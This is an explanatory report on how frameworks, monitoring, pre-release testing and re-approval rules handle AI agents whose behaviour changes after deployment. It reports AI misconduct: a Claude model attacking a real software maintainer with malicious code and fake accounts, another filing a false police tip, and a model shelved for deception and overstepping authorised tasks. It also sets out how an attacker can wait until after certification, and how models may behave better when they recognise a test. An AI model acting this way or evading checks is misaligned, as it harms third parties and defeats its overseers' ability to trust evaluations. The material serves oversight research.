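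Measure 2.6 covers failing safely. A chatbot can do this simply by declining to answer or passing the user to a person. An agent that stops halfway through a merge may leave the shop with half a catalogue, so to fail safely it may have to finish the job or undo the earlier steps. Either the agent or the software around it must also recognise that something is wrong. In the tests by Dabas and colleagues, irrelevant memories led agents to choose worse settings during routine tasks, and nothing about those tasks would have triggered an emergency stop.

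Manage 2.3 covers recovery from unforeseen risks, but an organisation has to prepare for that recovery before it knows what the risk is. The retailer can restore an agent's memory only if it was already keeping dated copies. Even after the visible instructions are restored, the agent may still behave differently, as in Tallam's first experiment. The retailer could then formally meet the provision without having recovered, so it needs to test the agent after the repair. Another subcategory, Measure 1.2, covers regular assessment of whether controls work, and a careful organisation could read it as including such a test.

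The three verbs in Manage 2.4 describe different actions. Superseding an agent means replacing it with another, which achieves little if the replacement inherits the old agent's notes. Disengaging it means removing it from a process, after which someone has to do the work by hand. Deactivating it requires control over every copy, which a developer gives up by publishing the model's weights. A business that uses such a model can still switch off its own copy, so the provision may be workable only for the business.

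Govern 1.7 calls for decommissioning that does not increase risk, so NIST recognises that switching a system off can do harm. Other subcategories call for an inventory of AI systems, contingency plans for failures in high-risk systems from outside suppliers, and consideration of alternatives that do not use AI. An organisation that did all this would be well placed to stop using a system. But the framework is voluntary, NIST lets users choose among the subcategories, and staff kept on because they can do an agent's job are an obvious candidate for cuts.

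ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, differs mainly in that outside auditors can certify an organisation against it. The certification covers how the organisation manages AI and doesn't guarantee anything about a particular system. The standard requires new risk assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes occur. It also requires the organisation to review whether its corrective actions worked, a check that NIST's framework only implies. Slow drift in an agent's memory is a problem for this standard too, because each note may look too minor to count as a significant change.

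### What monitoring can detect, and how soon

All of these remedies depend on somebody noticing the fault. NIST asked for monitoring in production in 2023, but three years later its staff found that the monitoring methods were still immature. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) drew on a review of 87 papers and three workshops in April and May 2025. About 200 outside experts took part, along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies.

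The report sorts monitoring into six categories:

- Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended.
- Operational monitoring covers the reliability of its infrastructure.
- Human factors monitoring covers how people interact with it and how good its outputs are.
- Security monitoring looks for attacks and misuse.
- Compliance monitoring compares the system with laws and rules.
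- Large-scale impacts monitoring looks for wide effects on people.

Rao, Keller and colleagues list detecting drift as a barrier, meaning a known obstacle to good monitoring. To detect drift, an operator needs a baseline, a threshold for how much deviation matters, and correct answers to compare with the system's outputs. Participants reported trouble with baselines and thresholds, and correct answers often arrive late, are expensive to get or don't exist. The retailer might not learn that a quick check missed an error until a customer complains about a price.

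Logging is another barrier because an agent's work may run across several machines and companies, each with its own records. Communication delays also make it impossible to capture every agent's state at one instant. This is especially a problem for systems whose behaviour depends on their history, because an investigator needs to know what the agent read and stored, and in what order, and separate logs may not preserve that order.

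The report leaves open how often to monitor. Participants asked whether to re-evaluate on a schedule or after particular events, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" They also asked about correction, including who can act on a finding and whether there is "some way to backtrack" after harm. The report records what practitioners find difficult, but it does not measure how long faults go unnoticed or how often monitoring fails.

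A simple calculation shows why a schedule alone is not enough. Suppose an operator checks an agent every $T$ days, and each check has an independent chance $p$ of catching a fault that is present. The first check comes on average $T/2$ days after the fault begins, and each miss adds another $T$ days, so the average delay is

$$\frac{T}{2} + T\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right) = T\left(\frac{1}{p} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

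If each check has a 50% chance of catching a fault, checking every 30 days finds it in 45 days on average. Weekly checks with a 10% chance each take longer, about 67 days. If a test can never trigger the fault, the operator will not find it by repeating that test on any schedule.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In one case in July, Fortune reported, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it seems to have done little harm. But it took about two months to detect and report, a delay that came to light in October 2026 and that the police called "unacceptable".

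Delay also means that the operator of a persistent agent has to discard more good work to restore a clean copy of its memory.

### The revision and the newer frameworks for agents

NIST is revising its framework, but no public draft appears to have come out by early December 2026. The only changes it has announced come from the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. These changes don't affect the seven provisions. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page also announces an April 2026 concept note for a version for operators of critical infrastructure.

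In other work, NIST has moved towards continual correction. In June 2026 it presented a mathematical proof, which extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning about incompleteness to AI, as support for a security model of continuous monitoring and updating (NIST, 2026). This model drops the goal of securing a system once and for all, but it depends even more on updates that reach every copy and work as intended.

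Singapore has gone further in writing guidance specifically for AI agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched a voluntary framework in January 2026 and published version 1.5, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), in May. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that the update added practices and case studies on multi-agent systems, third-party agents, and people's tendency to trust automated output too much.

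The most relevant change is that the Singapore framework treats the reversibility of an agent's actions as a factor in its risk, as the legal guide *What is the New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI?* explains. An organisation therefore has to ask before deployment whether it could undo what the agent does. For the retailer, an agent that drafts emails would count as less risky than one that sends them. This improves on assuming that recovery will be possible, but it covers only the agent's actions. An agent whose actions are all reversible can still build up memories that change its later choices.

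Singapore followed this in October with a starter kit for testing agents. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, reports that the kit checks the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it makes. Such a test could catch the retailer's agent choosing the quick check even when the finished catalogue happened to be correct. The government is reviewing its frameworks as agents become more autonomous, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026).

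*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, departs further from the 2023 assumptions than any other American guidance. It applies to AI in general, which the US government now calls "Super Intelligence". Under the guidance, organisations should expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses in their controls. They should test those controls, look for ways an agent could persist or copy model weights, and verify containment before letting an agent resume work.

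Its recommendations to keep clean baselines for recovery and to run agents on single-use infrastructure where possible both bear directly on retained effects. Single-use infrastructure leaves less behind for the next task, but it is hard to reconcile with a persistent agent, whose main attraction is that it remembers earlier tasks. The practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, so a retailer could easily conclude that they don't apply to it.

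Banks cannot stop handling payments while they repair an agent. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), a US bank regulator, has given its examiners a framework that covers whether a bank can contain and recover from an agent's failure while critical business continues. The framework also ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure, so a simple agent that can start transactions may need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

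None of these documents settles who must act when several organisations share control of a system. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, but NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists the division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users as future work.

### Do the frameworks assume linear cause and effect?

*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) makes the more fundamental criticism that such frameworks are based on a mistaken view of what they govern. It argues that risk-based regulation depends on three assumptions: that people can list the risks in advance, that causes lead to effects in stable ways, and that rules restrain a system without otherwise changing how it behaves. Paz thinks all three fail for AI because companies and users adapt to the rules and harm emerges from their interactions.

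Paz illustrates this with a hypothetical regulator that wants to prevent discrimination in hiring and imposes strict requirements on high-risk systems. Companies respond by splitting one system into a filter, a recommendation tool and a human sign-off, each below the high-risk threshold. Every part passes its audit, but the combination still produces discrimination. Small firms that cannot afford the compliance work leave the market. The mechanism is plausible. Paz says the pattern recurs in practice but documents no case, so the example cannot show how common it is.

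Much of the criticism misdescribes NIST's framework. Paz cites the framework once, as an example of the dominant approach, and quotes none of its provisions. The first assumption conflicts with Measure 3.1 on unanticipated risks and Manage 2.3 on previously unknown ones. The second conflicts with NIST's account of risks as arising partly from interactions between AI systems and the social setting in which people use them. NIST also warns in the Core that decisions at a later stage can undermine good intentions at an earlier one. The framework sets no legal risk classes, so there is no threshold for a company to stay below. That part of the criticism fits the EU AI Act better.

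Other parts of the text give Paz some support. Several measurement provisions, including those on monitoring and safety, apply to matters "as identified in the map function". An organisation that never listed its agent's memory as a component could monitor everything on its list and still miss a problem that starts in the memory. Manage 2.4 covers departures from intended use, so it may not apply to harm from a system that works as intended. NIST also lists "transferring" a risk among the acceptable responses, which is close to the displacement of harm that Paz describes, although a separate provision covers documenting the risks that remain for buyers and users.

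Paz's alternative is closer to NIST's approach than the criticism suggests. It calls for continuous monitoring, provisional rules and built-in means of revision and rollback. But Paz also argues that some developments can no longer be reversed by the time their harms are visible, and in those cases revising the rule would come too late.

Linearity also seems to be the wrong focus, because it doesn't determine whether people can correct a system or undo what it has done. A chatbot without memory may react unpredictably to a small change in wording, but it starts afresh in the next conversation. When the retailer's agent emails the payroll file to a supplier, cause and effect are simple, but nobody can take the email back. The 2023 framework largely doesn't examine whether people will still be able to stop a system, reach it and restore it when they discover that they need to.

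## What can a review before release show about later behaviour?

Before release, a developer still holds every copy of a model and no customer depends on it, so faults are easier to correct than they will be later. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the following month. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. These tests check whether a model tends to act as its developer and users intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

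Review worked here because the tests brought out a fault that was already present, and because OpenAI was willing to give up a launch over it. The decision is weaker evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026). When a developer keeps revising a model until it passes, it may pass partly by luck. Suppose, for illustration, that each flawed version has a 5 per cent chance of passing, independently of the others. If a developer tests ten flawed versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent. This risk is a good reason to keep some tests hidden from the staff who do the repairs.

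### What companies test, and what they promise afterwards

Company reviews also cover capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Developers set thresholds in advance and promise stronger safeguards for any model that crosses one. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed an earlier Astra model at the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the first time the company had done so. OpenAI judged that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had previously said only that Astra might reach this level, and it changed its assessment after more tests.

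Capability results probably stay valid for longer than alignment results. A model's capabilities depend mostly on its weights and tools, so a finding that it cannot break into a bank should hold until someone retrains it, gives it better tools or finds a better way to prompt it. The tendencies that alignment tests measure depend more on context, and a persistent agent's context keeps growing as its memory does.

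OpenAI now checks its models over a longer period than the weeks before launch. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring once staff use a model internally, and further protections at public release. The company says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI eventually wants a safety case, a full argument from evidence like those used in aviation, but accepts that new abilities at each level make such rigour hard to achieve.

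OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements include rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

A developer may also discover after release that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to be the most definite about the consequences. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. The October 2024 version also covered discoveries made after release. Anthropic would first apply interim safeguards to the model and, if those were inadequate, replace it with a less capable one.

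In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) released a third version of its scaling policy, which it describes as voluntary and which no longer contains a general promise to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, is organised around a safety roadmap, published risk reports and external review. Outsiders now have more to read but less assurance about what Anthropic will do if the findings are bad.

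The other two large developers have been less specific. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for a new review when deployment conditions change so much that the old reports no longer apply, for example when the company releases a model's weights. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that a rewrite was under way in August 2026 and that the company's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to its computing load. Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company keeps updating its safety case and safeguards after release. Neither version makes withdrawal automatic when a problem is discovered after release. An agent that slowly fills its memory in a customer's office would be unlikely to prompt a new review under either version, because the developer has changed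 nothing.

### Official testing and legal duties

Most government testing of frontier models depends on the developers' consent. The UK AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. Its American counterpart is CAISSI, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It also works through voluntary agreements and concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

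ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the American centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and no permanent leader. It has also stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said that the government had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. NIST does list evaluations of Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, but once people outside the company can download such a model, a review can only warn people about it.

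The newest federal measure is the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026). Under the order, developers may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, with the help of a classified test of cyber abilities. The order expressly creates no requirement for a licence or approval.

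The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes. It recommends having federally funded research centres do the checking, because they do not depend on developers for money. Secrecy makes the scheme even harder to judge. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised the testing framework in August without publishing it. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reports that the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. In September, six companies also signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants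 Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). ABC News reported that by early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance.

Legislatures have imposed firmer duties, and GovAI describes the companies' own frameworks as a foundation for them. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely mainly on publication and incident reports.

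| Rule | Around release | After release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Evaluate the model, assess its risks and report to the EU's AI Office | Monitor, report serious incidents and, under the code, restrict or withdraw the model if the risk becomes unacceptable | Act binding, code voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, and a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model | Report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Binding on large developers |
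| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Option to give the government up to 30 days' access | No duty | Voluntary |

None of these rules requires a developer to get government permission before releasing a general-purpose model. The EU has a separate procedure, conformity assessment, for AI systems in high-risk uses.

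### From a clean test to a failure rate

Suppose a developer gives the online retailer's agent 3,000 independent test tasks and it fails none of them. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^{3000}$. The highest rate that would still give a clean result 5 per cent of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%$$

The developer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. Below that rate, 100,000 tasks in ordinary use would produce fewer than about 100 failures on average. If the agent's accumulated memory later raises the rate to 0.5 per cent, the same number of tasks will produce about 500.

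A larger test would not have prevented this, because the developer tested the agent before it had the problem. If the developer had given the same 3,000 tasks to the agent with its later memory, the chance of a clean result would have been $0.995^{3000}$, or about 3 in 10 million.

Test results are also an unreliable guide to later behaviour if the test tasks don't represent the real ones. If 1 per cent of the retailer's tasks involve a type of supplier file that the developer left out of the test, and the agent gets half of those wrong, it will fail on 0.5 per cent of all its tasks, even if it does everything else perfectly and its memory never changes.

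It matters just as much that the tasks are independent. Developers often produce a large test by rewording a small number of situations. If the 3,000 tasks were 100 versions of each of 30 situations, and the agent handled every version of a situation the same way, the developer would in effect have run only 30 tests. The upper limit on the failure rate would then be about 9.5 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

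For a review before release to predict later behaviour, the agent must also behave in tests as it would in use. More tests can't establish this, since they only show how the agent behaves when tested.

### What a one-time certificate leaves open

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) calculates how much harm remains possible when that last condition fails in the worst way. In the paper's model, an evaluator watches a robot or an agent over a series of trials and certifies it once the evidence is good enough. An attacker can interfere with the system, for instance by altering the text an agent receives from its tools, but waits until the system is certified to do so.

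The proof relies on the fact that, until certification, the evaluator's observations have exactly the same probabilities with or without an attacker. Any procedure therefore certifies the attacked system as often as the unattacked one, even if it adapts its questions as it goes or picks them at random.

Singh then puts a number on the damage. Let $H$ be the number of uninspected tasks that the certificate permits, $v$ the failure rate under attack and $p$ the rate without it. Suppose the procedure certifies an unattacked system with probability at least $1-\gamma$. Some attacker can then cause, on average, at least this many extra failures:

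$$H\,(v-p)\,(1-\gamma)$$

At the rates in the retailer's example, a procedure that passes 95 per cent of unattacked systems allows $100{,}000 \times 0.004 \times 0.95 = 380$ extra failures over 100,000 tasks. A stricter test can reduce this number only by rejecting more of the systems that should pass. Postponing the certificate does not reduce it if the same number of uninspected tasks follows.

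Stricter tests also need many more trials. In one of Singh's simulated robot settings, the event being counted had a reference rate of 45 per cent. Ruling out a rate one percentage point higher would take about 23,000 trials on average, but the evaluation allowed 40.

The theorem rests on strong assumptions:

- The attacker can tell when the system has received its certificate, and still has access afterwards.
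- While the attacker is inactive, the system behaves exactly as it would without an attacker.
- Nobody can revoke the certificate, and nobody inspects the work that follows it.

Proposals for continuing assurance are based on dropping the last of these assumptions. A second theorem shows that, against one common statistical test, an attacker can do no better than wait until the certificate is issued. The theorem also assumes that interference in one trial has no effect on later ones, and Singh cautions that anyone applying it to poisoned memory would first have to show that this holds.

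The first assumption is easier to meet than it looks. Singh gave a language model the attacker's role, hid the certificate from it, and gave it only unreliable hints about whether the assessment was still going on. The model's stated probability that the assessment was over was 0.07 during the assessment and 0.74 afterwards. When the hints were random, the figures were 0.14 and 0.49.

In other experiments, Singh measured the damage caused by interference after certification. In a simulated bank, it caused an average of 1.98 extra security violations over four tasks. In simulated robot collaboration, the robots received commands that would bring them too close together in 34 of 36 episodes after certification. That figure overstates the effect of the interference, because such commands also occurred in 22.5 per cent of unattacked calibration episodes in one setting and 45 per cent in the other.

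Ordinary drift is easier to test for because no attacker is waiting for the system to be certified before acting. An evaluator who loads the retailer's agent with older agents' memories has a fair chance of triggering the fault, whereas Singh's attacker would stay inactive during that test too.

### Can smaller tests predict a loss of control?

Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside effective human control and that people would find it very difficult or impossible to regain it. Nobody can safely produce a real case in order to study it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, therefore ask whether a set of cheaper tests can predict how models behave in long simulations of such failures. Their score multiplies three quantities:

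$$\text{score} = M \times C \times E$$

$M$ stands for misaligned motive, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. $C$ is the capability to do harm, and $E$ is the ability to evade monitoring. The researchers divided these factors into 13 aspects and measured them with 29 tasks. Because they multiply the factors, a model scores high only if all three are present. A very capable model with no misaligned motive would score close to zero.

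The score was validated on 400 written cases, 20 for each of 20 risk scenarios. In one group of scenarios, for example, several AI systems cooperate to get around restrictions that none could easily overcome alone. A case counted as a failure only if the model achieved the harmful objective and a second model, GPT-4.1, did not detect this when reading the record afterwards. Across 13 models, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84. For individual pairs of model and scenario, it was 0.57.

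These results are encouraging for anyone deciding which models deserve closer scrutiny. The score also provided information that capability alone did not. Gemini 3 Pro failed more often than GPT-5.2 despite having similar capabilities, a difference that Huang and colleagues attribute to monitoring evasion. They also found that fine-tuning and monitoring aimed at a model's weaknesses lowered its failure rate without harming its general performance.

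The correlation of 0.84 is imprecise. With 13 models, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95, and five of the models come from the same Qwen family, so the effective sample is even smaller. The 20 cases of each scenario differ only in surface details, so the 400 cases also contain less information than 400 independent cases would. At the lower correlation of 0.57, the score accounts for only about a third of the variation between individual pairs, and an operator who wants to know how one model will behave in one job needs a prediction at that level of detail.

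The researchers built each scenario by combining one aspect from each of the three factors that the score measures, so it is not very surprising that tests of those aspects predict the results. More importantly, the study shows only that one set of tests can predict another. The researchers have not yet compared the score with what models do after release, and a model that behaves better whenever it recognises a test could do well on both sets.

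### How to read what a model does in a test

During a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute, which had given the model internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards, says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

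One possible explanation for the attack was that the model took the whole situation for an exercise. The institute tested this by replaying the scenario, and published the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). In replays where the institute told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked just as often. When asked separately about such an attack, the model often said it would be harmful.

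The replays rule out the simplest explanation, that the model would have held back if it had been told the target was real. At least two others remain. The model may have disbelieved the statement, since a test designer could easily include it in a fictional scenario, or it may have believed the statement and attacked anyway. These explanations call for different fixes and predict different behaviour in ordinary use. The model's actions also did not match its answers, which is a reason for reviewers to be cautious about relying on what a model says it would do.

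Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, which looks like progress. But they also said more often that they were being tested. Suppose a model attacks in 2 per cent of replays, remarks in 80 per cent of them that it is in a test, and never attacks in those. All its attacks then fall in the remaining 20 per cent of replays, where its attack rate is

$$\frac{0.02}{1 - 0.80} = 10\%$$

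If real use resembles the replays in which the model did not notice the test, the reviewer should worry about the 10 per cent figure rather than the 2 per cent. These figures are hypothetical, and the newer models may well be safer. A reviewer could compare the two groups of replays directly, but this would give only a rough answer, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention one without acting on the suspicion.

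## When does a changed system need a new approval?

A review before release covers one version of a system, but the developer and its customers usually keep changing it. The EU AI Act has re-approval rules for high-risk uses of AI, and the United States has comparable rules for medical devices. Both rely on comparing the changed system with the assessed version, so they work best when the change is deliberate and there are good records of the earlier version.

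### The EU rule

The AI Act treats two groups of systems as high-risk. The first is AI in products, such as many medical devices, that already need an outside safety check under EU law. The second is AI for listed purposes in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The provider, normally the company that sells the system under its own name, must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. These duties apply from December 2027 for the listed purposes and from August 2028 for products.

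The provider assesses the system for an intended purpose, meaning the use described in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, including the specific context and conditions of use. For recruitment tools and most other listed uses, the provider does this itself, and no outside body has to approve the tool before it goes on sale.

Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification. A change qualifies if it meets three conditions:

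1. It happens after the system has gone on the market or into service.
2. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
3. It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it alters the intended purpose.

The modified system then counts as a new one and needs a new conformity assessment. If a customer made the change, the customer becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, companies can skip tests on anything the change did not affect.

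Article 43(4) adds an exemption for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the provider must have assessed these changes at the time of the conformity assessment. A provider therefore cannot qualify for the exemption just by warning customers that the system will learn.

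Article 15 separately requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a recruitment tool might rank older applicants low, so managers hire few of them, and the next round of training data seems to confirm the ranking. Providers must address this feedback loop even if the learning itself is exempt from re-approval.

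The EU AI Act's *Article 96* requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification but sets no deadline. The Commission appears not to have published them by early December 2026. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists them as planned, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, which covers guidelines issued up to the summer, includes none on this subject. Most of the technical standards that would turn the Act's requirements into concrete tests are also missing. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, only one had been published, on quality management.

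### A recruitment tool in four variants

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) works through cases that the missing guidelines would need to settle. CERRE, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, is a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and companies. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that provided support or input for the series that includes this paper, and companies like these would benefit if they could update their systems without a new assessment. CERRE states that the views are the author's own.

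In the first case, a retailer buys a tool for screening job applications, which the vendor has assessed for ranking candidates for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. CERRE considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate them.

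The paper then considers four smaller changes and leaves the answers open.

| Change | Why it may be routine | Why it may be substantial |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies | The use is still recruitment, with the same data and functions | The vendor assessed it only for entry-level shop jobs |
| The retailer periodically retrains it on the latest twelve months of applications | The data are of the same kind | Performance may shift between demographic groups |
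| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist | The vendor supplied the controls for doing this | The risks may change even though the code does not |
| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model | The vendor may have planned for upgrades | Accuracy changes significantly |

Using the tool for all vacancies looks like a substantial change under the Act's wording, because a tool's intended purpose includes the context in which it is used. A tool assessed on applicants for shop jobs may be poor at ranking accountants. CERRE is less sure, because the new use falls under the same item on the Act's list. If the change is substantial, the retailer becomes the legal provider of a tool it did not build. The vendor must help with the new assessment, but it is unclear how much help the Act requires.

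Whether retraining or a change to the scoring weights needs a new approval depends on what the vendor assessed at the start. A vendor can plan for regular retraining and set limits on how far accuracy may differ between groups. Adjustable weights are harder to cover, because five weights with ten settings each give 100,000 combinations. A vendor that tested only the default has foreseen that customers will change the settings but has not assessed the effects.

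A vendor can announce in 2027 that it will install a new model in 2028, but it cannot assess a model that does not yet exist. The upgrade should count as a planned change only if the vendor decided in advance which tests any replacement must pass, and the replacement passes them. Otherwise a vendor could exempt almost any change from a new approval by adding one sentence to the technical documentation. CERRE observes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. When a provider also carries out that assessment, nobody outside the company has to review the choice before release.

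CERRE recommends that the guidelines list changes that do and do not count, as existing EU guidance on medical software does. Another possible model is the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products that uses almost the same definition. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announced non-binding guidance in July 2026 that covers the term and includes 67 practical examples. The draft's test was whether an update introduces risks that were not anticipated in the original risk assessment. For the recruitment tool, this test would give more weight to effects on applicants than to the size of the software change.

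### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, has a more detailed way of allowing for planned changes. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. In February 2020, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps users capture ultrasound images of the heart, with a plan for future modifications. Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve such plans in December 2022. The agency issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

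Under the guidance, a plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. It also states whether they will happen automatically or by hand, and whether every device will receive the same change.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update. It includes the performance criteria that a modified version must meet.
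- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how one change may affect another, and their combined effect.

A manufacturer that follows an authorised plan can make the listed changes without a new application. If a modified version fails the plan's criteria, the manufacturer should not release it. The device must keep its intended use, so a manufacturer could not use a plan for more accurate heart imaging to turn the software into a tool for diagnosing lung disease.

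The American approach handles a replaced model better than a general statement that upgrades will follow, because the manufacturer must commit to tests and pass marks before it knows the results. An outside authority also judges whether the tests are adequate. Under the AI Act, a careful provider of a recruitment tool could write an equally good plan, but it would judge the tests itself. The American approach is better suited to narrow products, however. The FDA's guidance favours a limited number of specific changes that a manufacturer can verify, and the developer of a general-purpose agent would struggle to list the changes it expects over the next year.

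### When a permitted update affects other systems

CERRE's second case concerns a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. Each system has passed its conformity assessment and performs acceptably on its own.

- System A estimates, before an operation, the patient's risk of death or major complications within 30 days.
- System B suggests how much anaesthetic to give, and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
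- System C monitors patients on the ward. It raises the alarm sooner for those whom A rated as high-risk and tolerates larger changes in the others, to avoid needless alarms.
- System D helps to allocate intensive-care beds and plan discharges, partly on the basis of C's estimates.

A's vendor retrains it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The update is within a change control plan that the vendor declared in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But B and C passed their tests with A's old scores, and C may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

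In a hypothetical case, the old version of A rated 300 of every 1,000 elderly patients as high-risk, and the new version rates 200. The 100 patients no longer rated high-risk now get C's looser alarm settings. If the tighter settings used to catch early deterioration in 5 per cent of them, the alarm may now come late or not at all for five patients. D may then recommend discharging some of those five because C's estimates look normal. This could happen even if all of A's ratings are correct, because the tighter settings could have been compensating for a weakness in C.

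Nobody in this example has clearly broken a re-approval rule. A's vendor made a permitted improvement, and C's vendor did nothing. The hospital is best placed to see the whole chain, but it changed none of the systems. The AI Act requires providers to monitor their systems after release, and suppliers to agree in writing on the information and help they will give, but CERRE finds that the Act largely does not cover how companies should tell one another about modifications.

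The FDA's impact assessment would not reliably catch the problem either. It covers interactions between planned changes to one device, and A's vendor may not know which other products use A's scores. The hospital could run the old and new versions of A on past patients and compare the alarms C would have raised, but only if A's vendor gives notice of the update and makes both versions available.

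### Small changes that add up

Changes to a single system can also build up without any one of them appearing important. Suppose the vendor of the recruitment tool measures the gap between the shares of men and women who reach the shortlist. Let $m_0$ be that gap in the version it assessed, in percentage points, and $m_t$ the gap after the $t$-th retraining. The vendor calls a retraining routine if

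$$|m_t - m_{t-1}| < 2$$

Twelve monthly retrainings that each move the gap by 1.5 points in the same direction will all pass, although together they move it by 18 points. If the direction were random each month, the typical total movement would still be about $1.5 \times \sqrt{12} \approx 5.2$ points. Comparing each version with the assessed one avoids this:

$$|m_t - m_0| < 2$$

With steady movement in one direction, the second retraining would fail this test.

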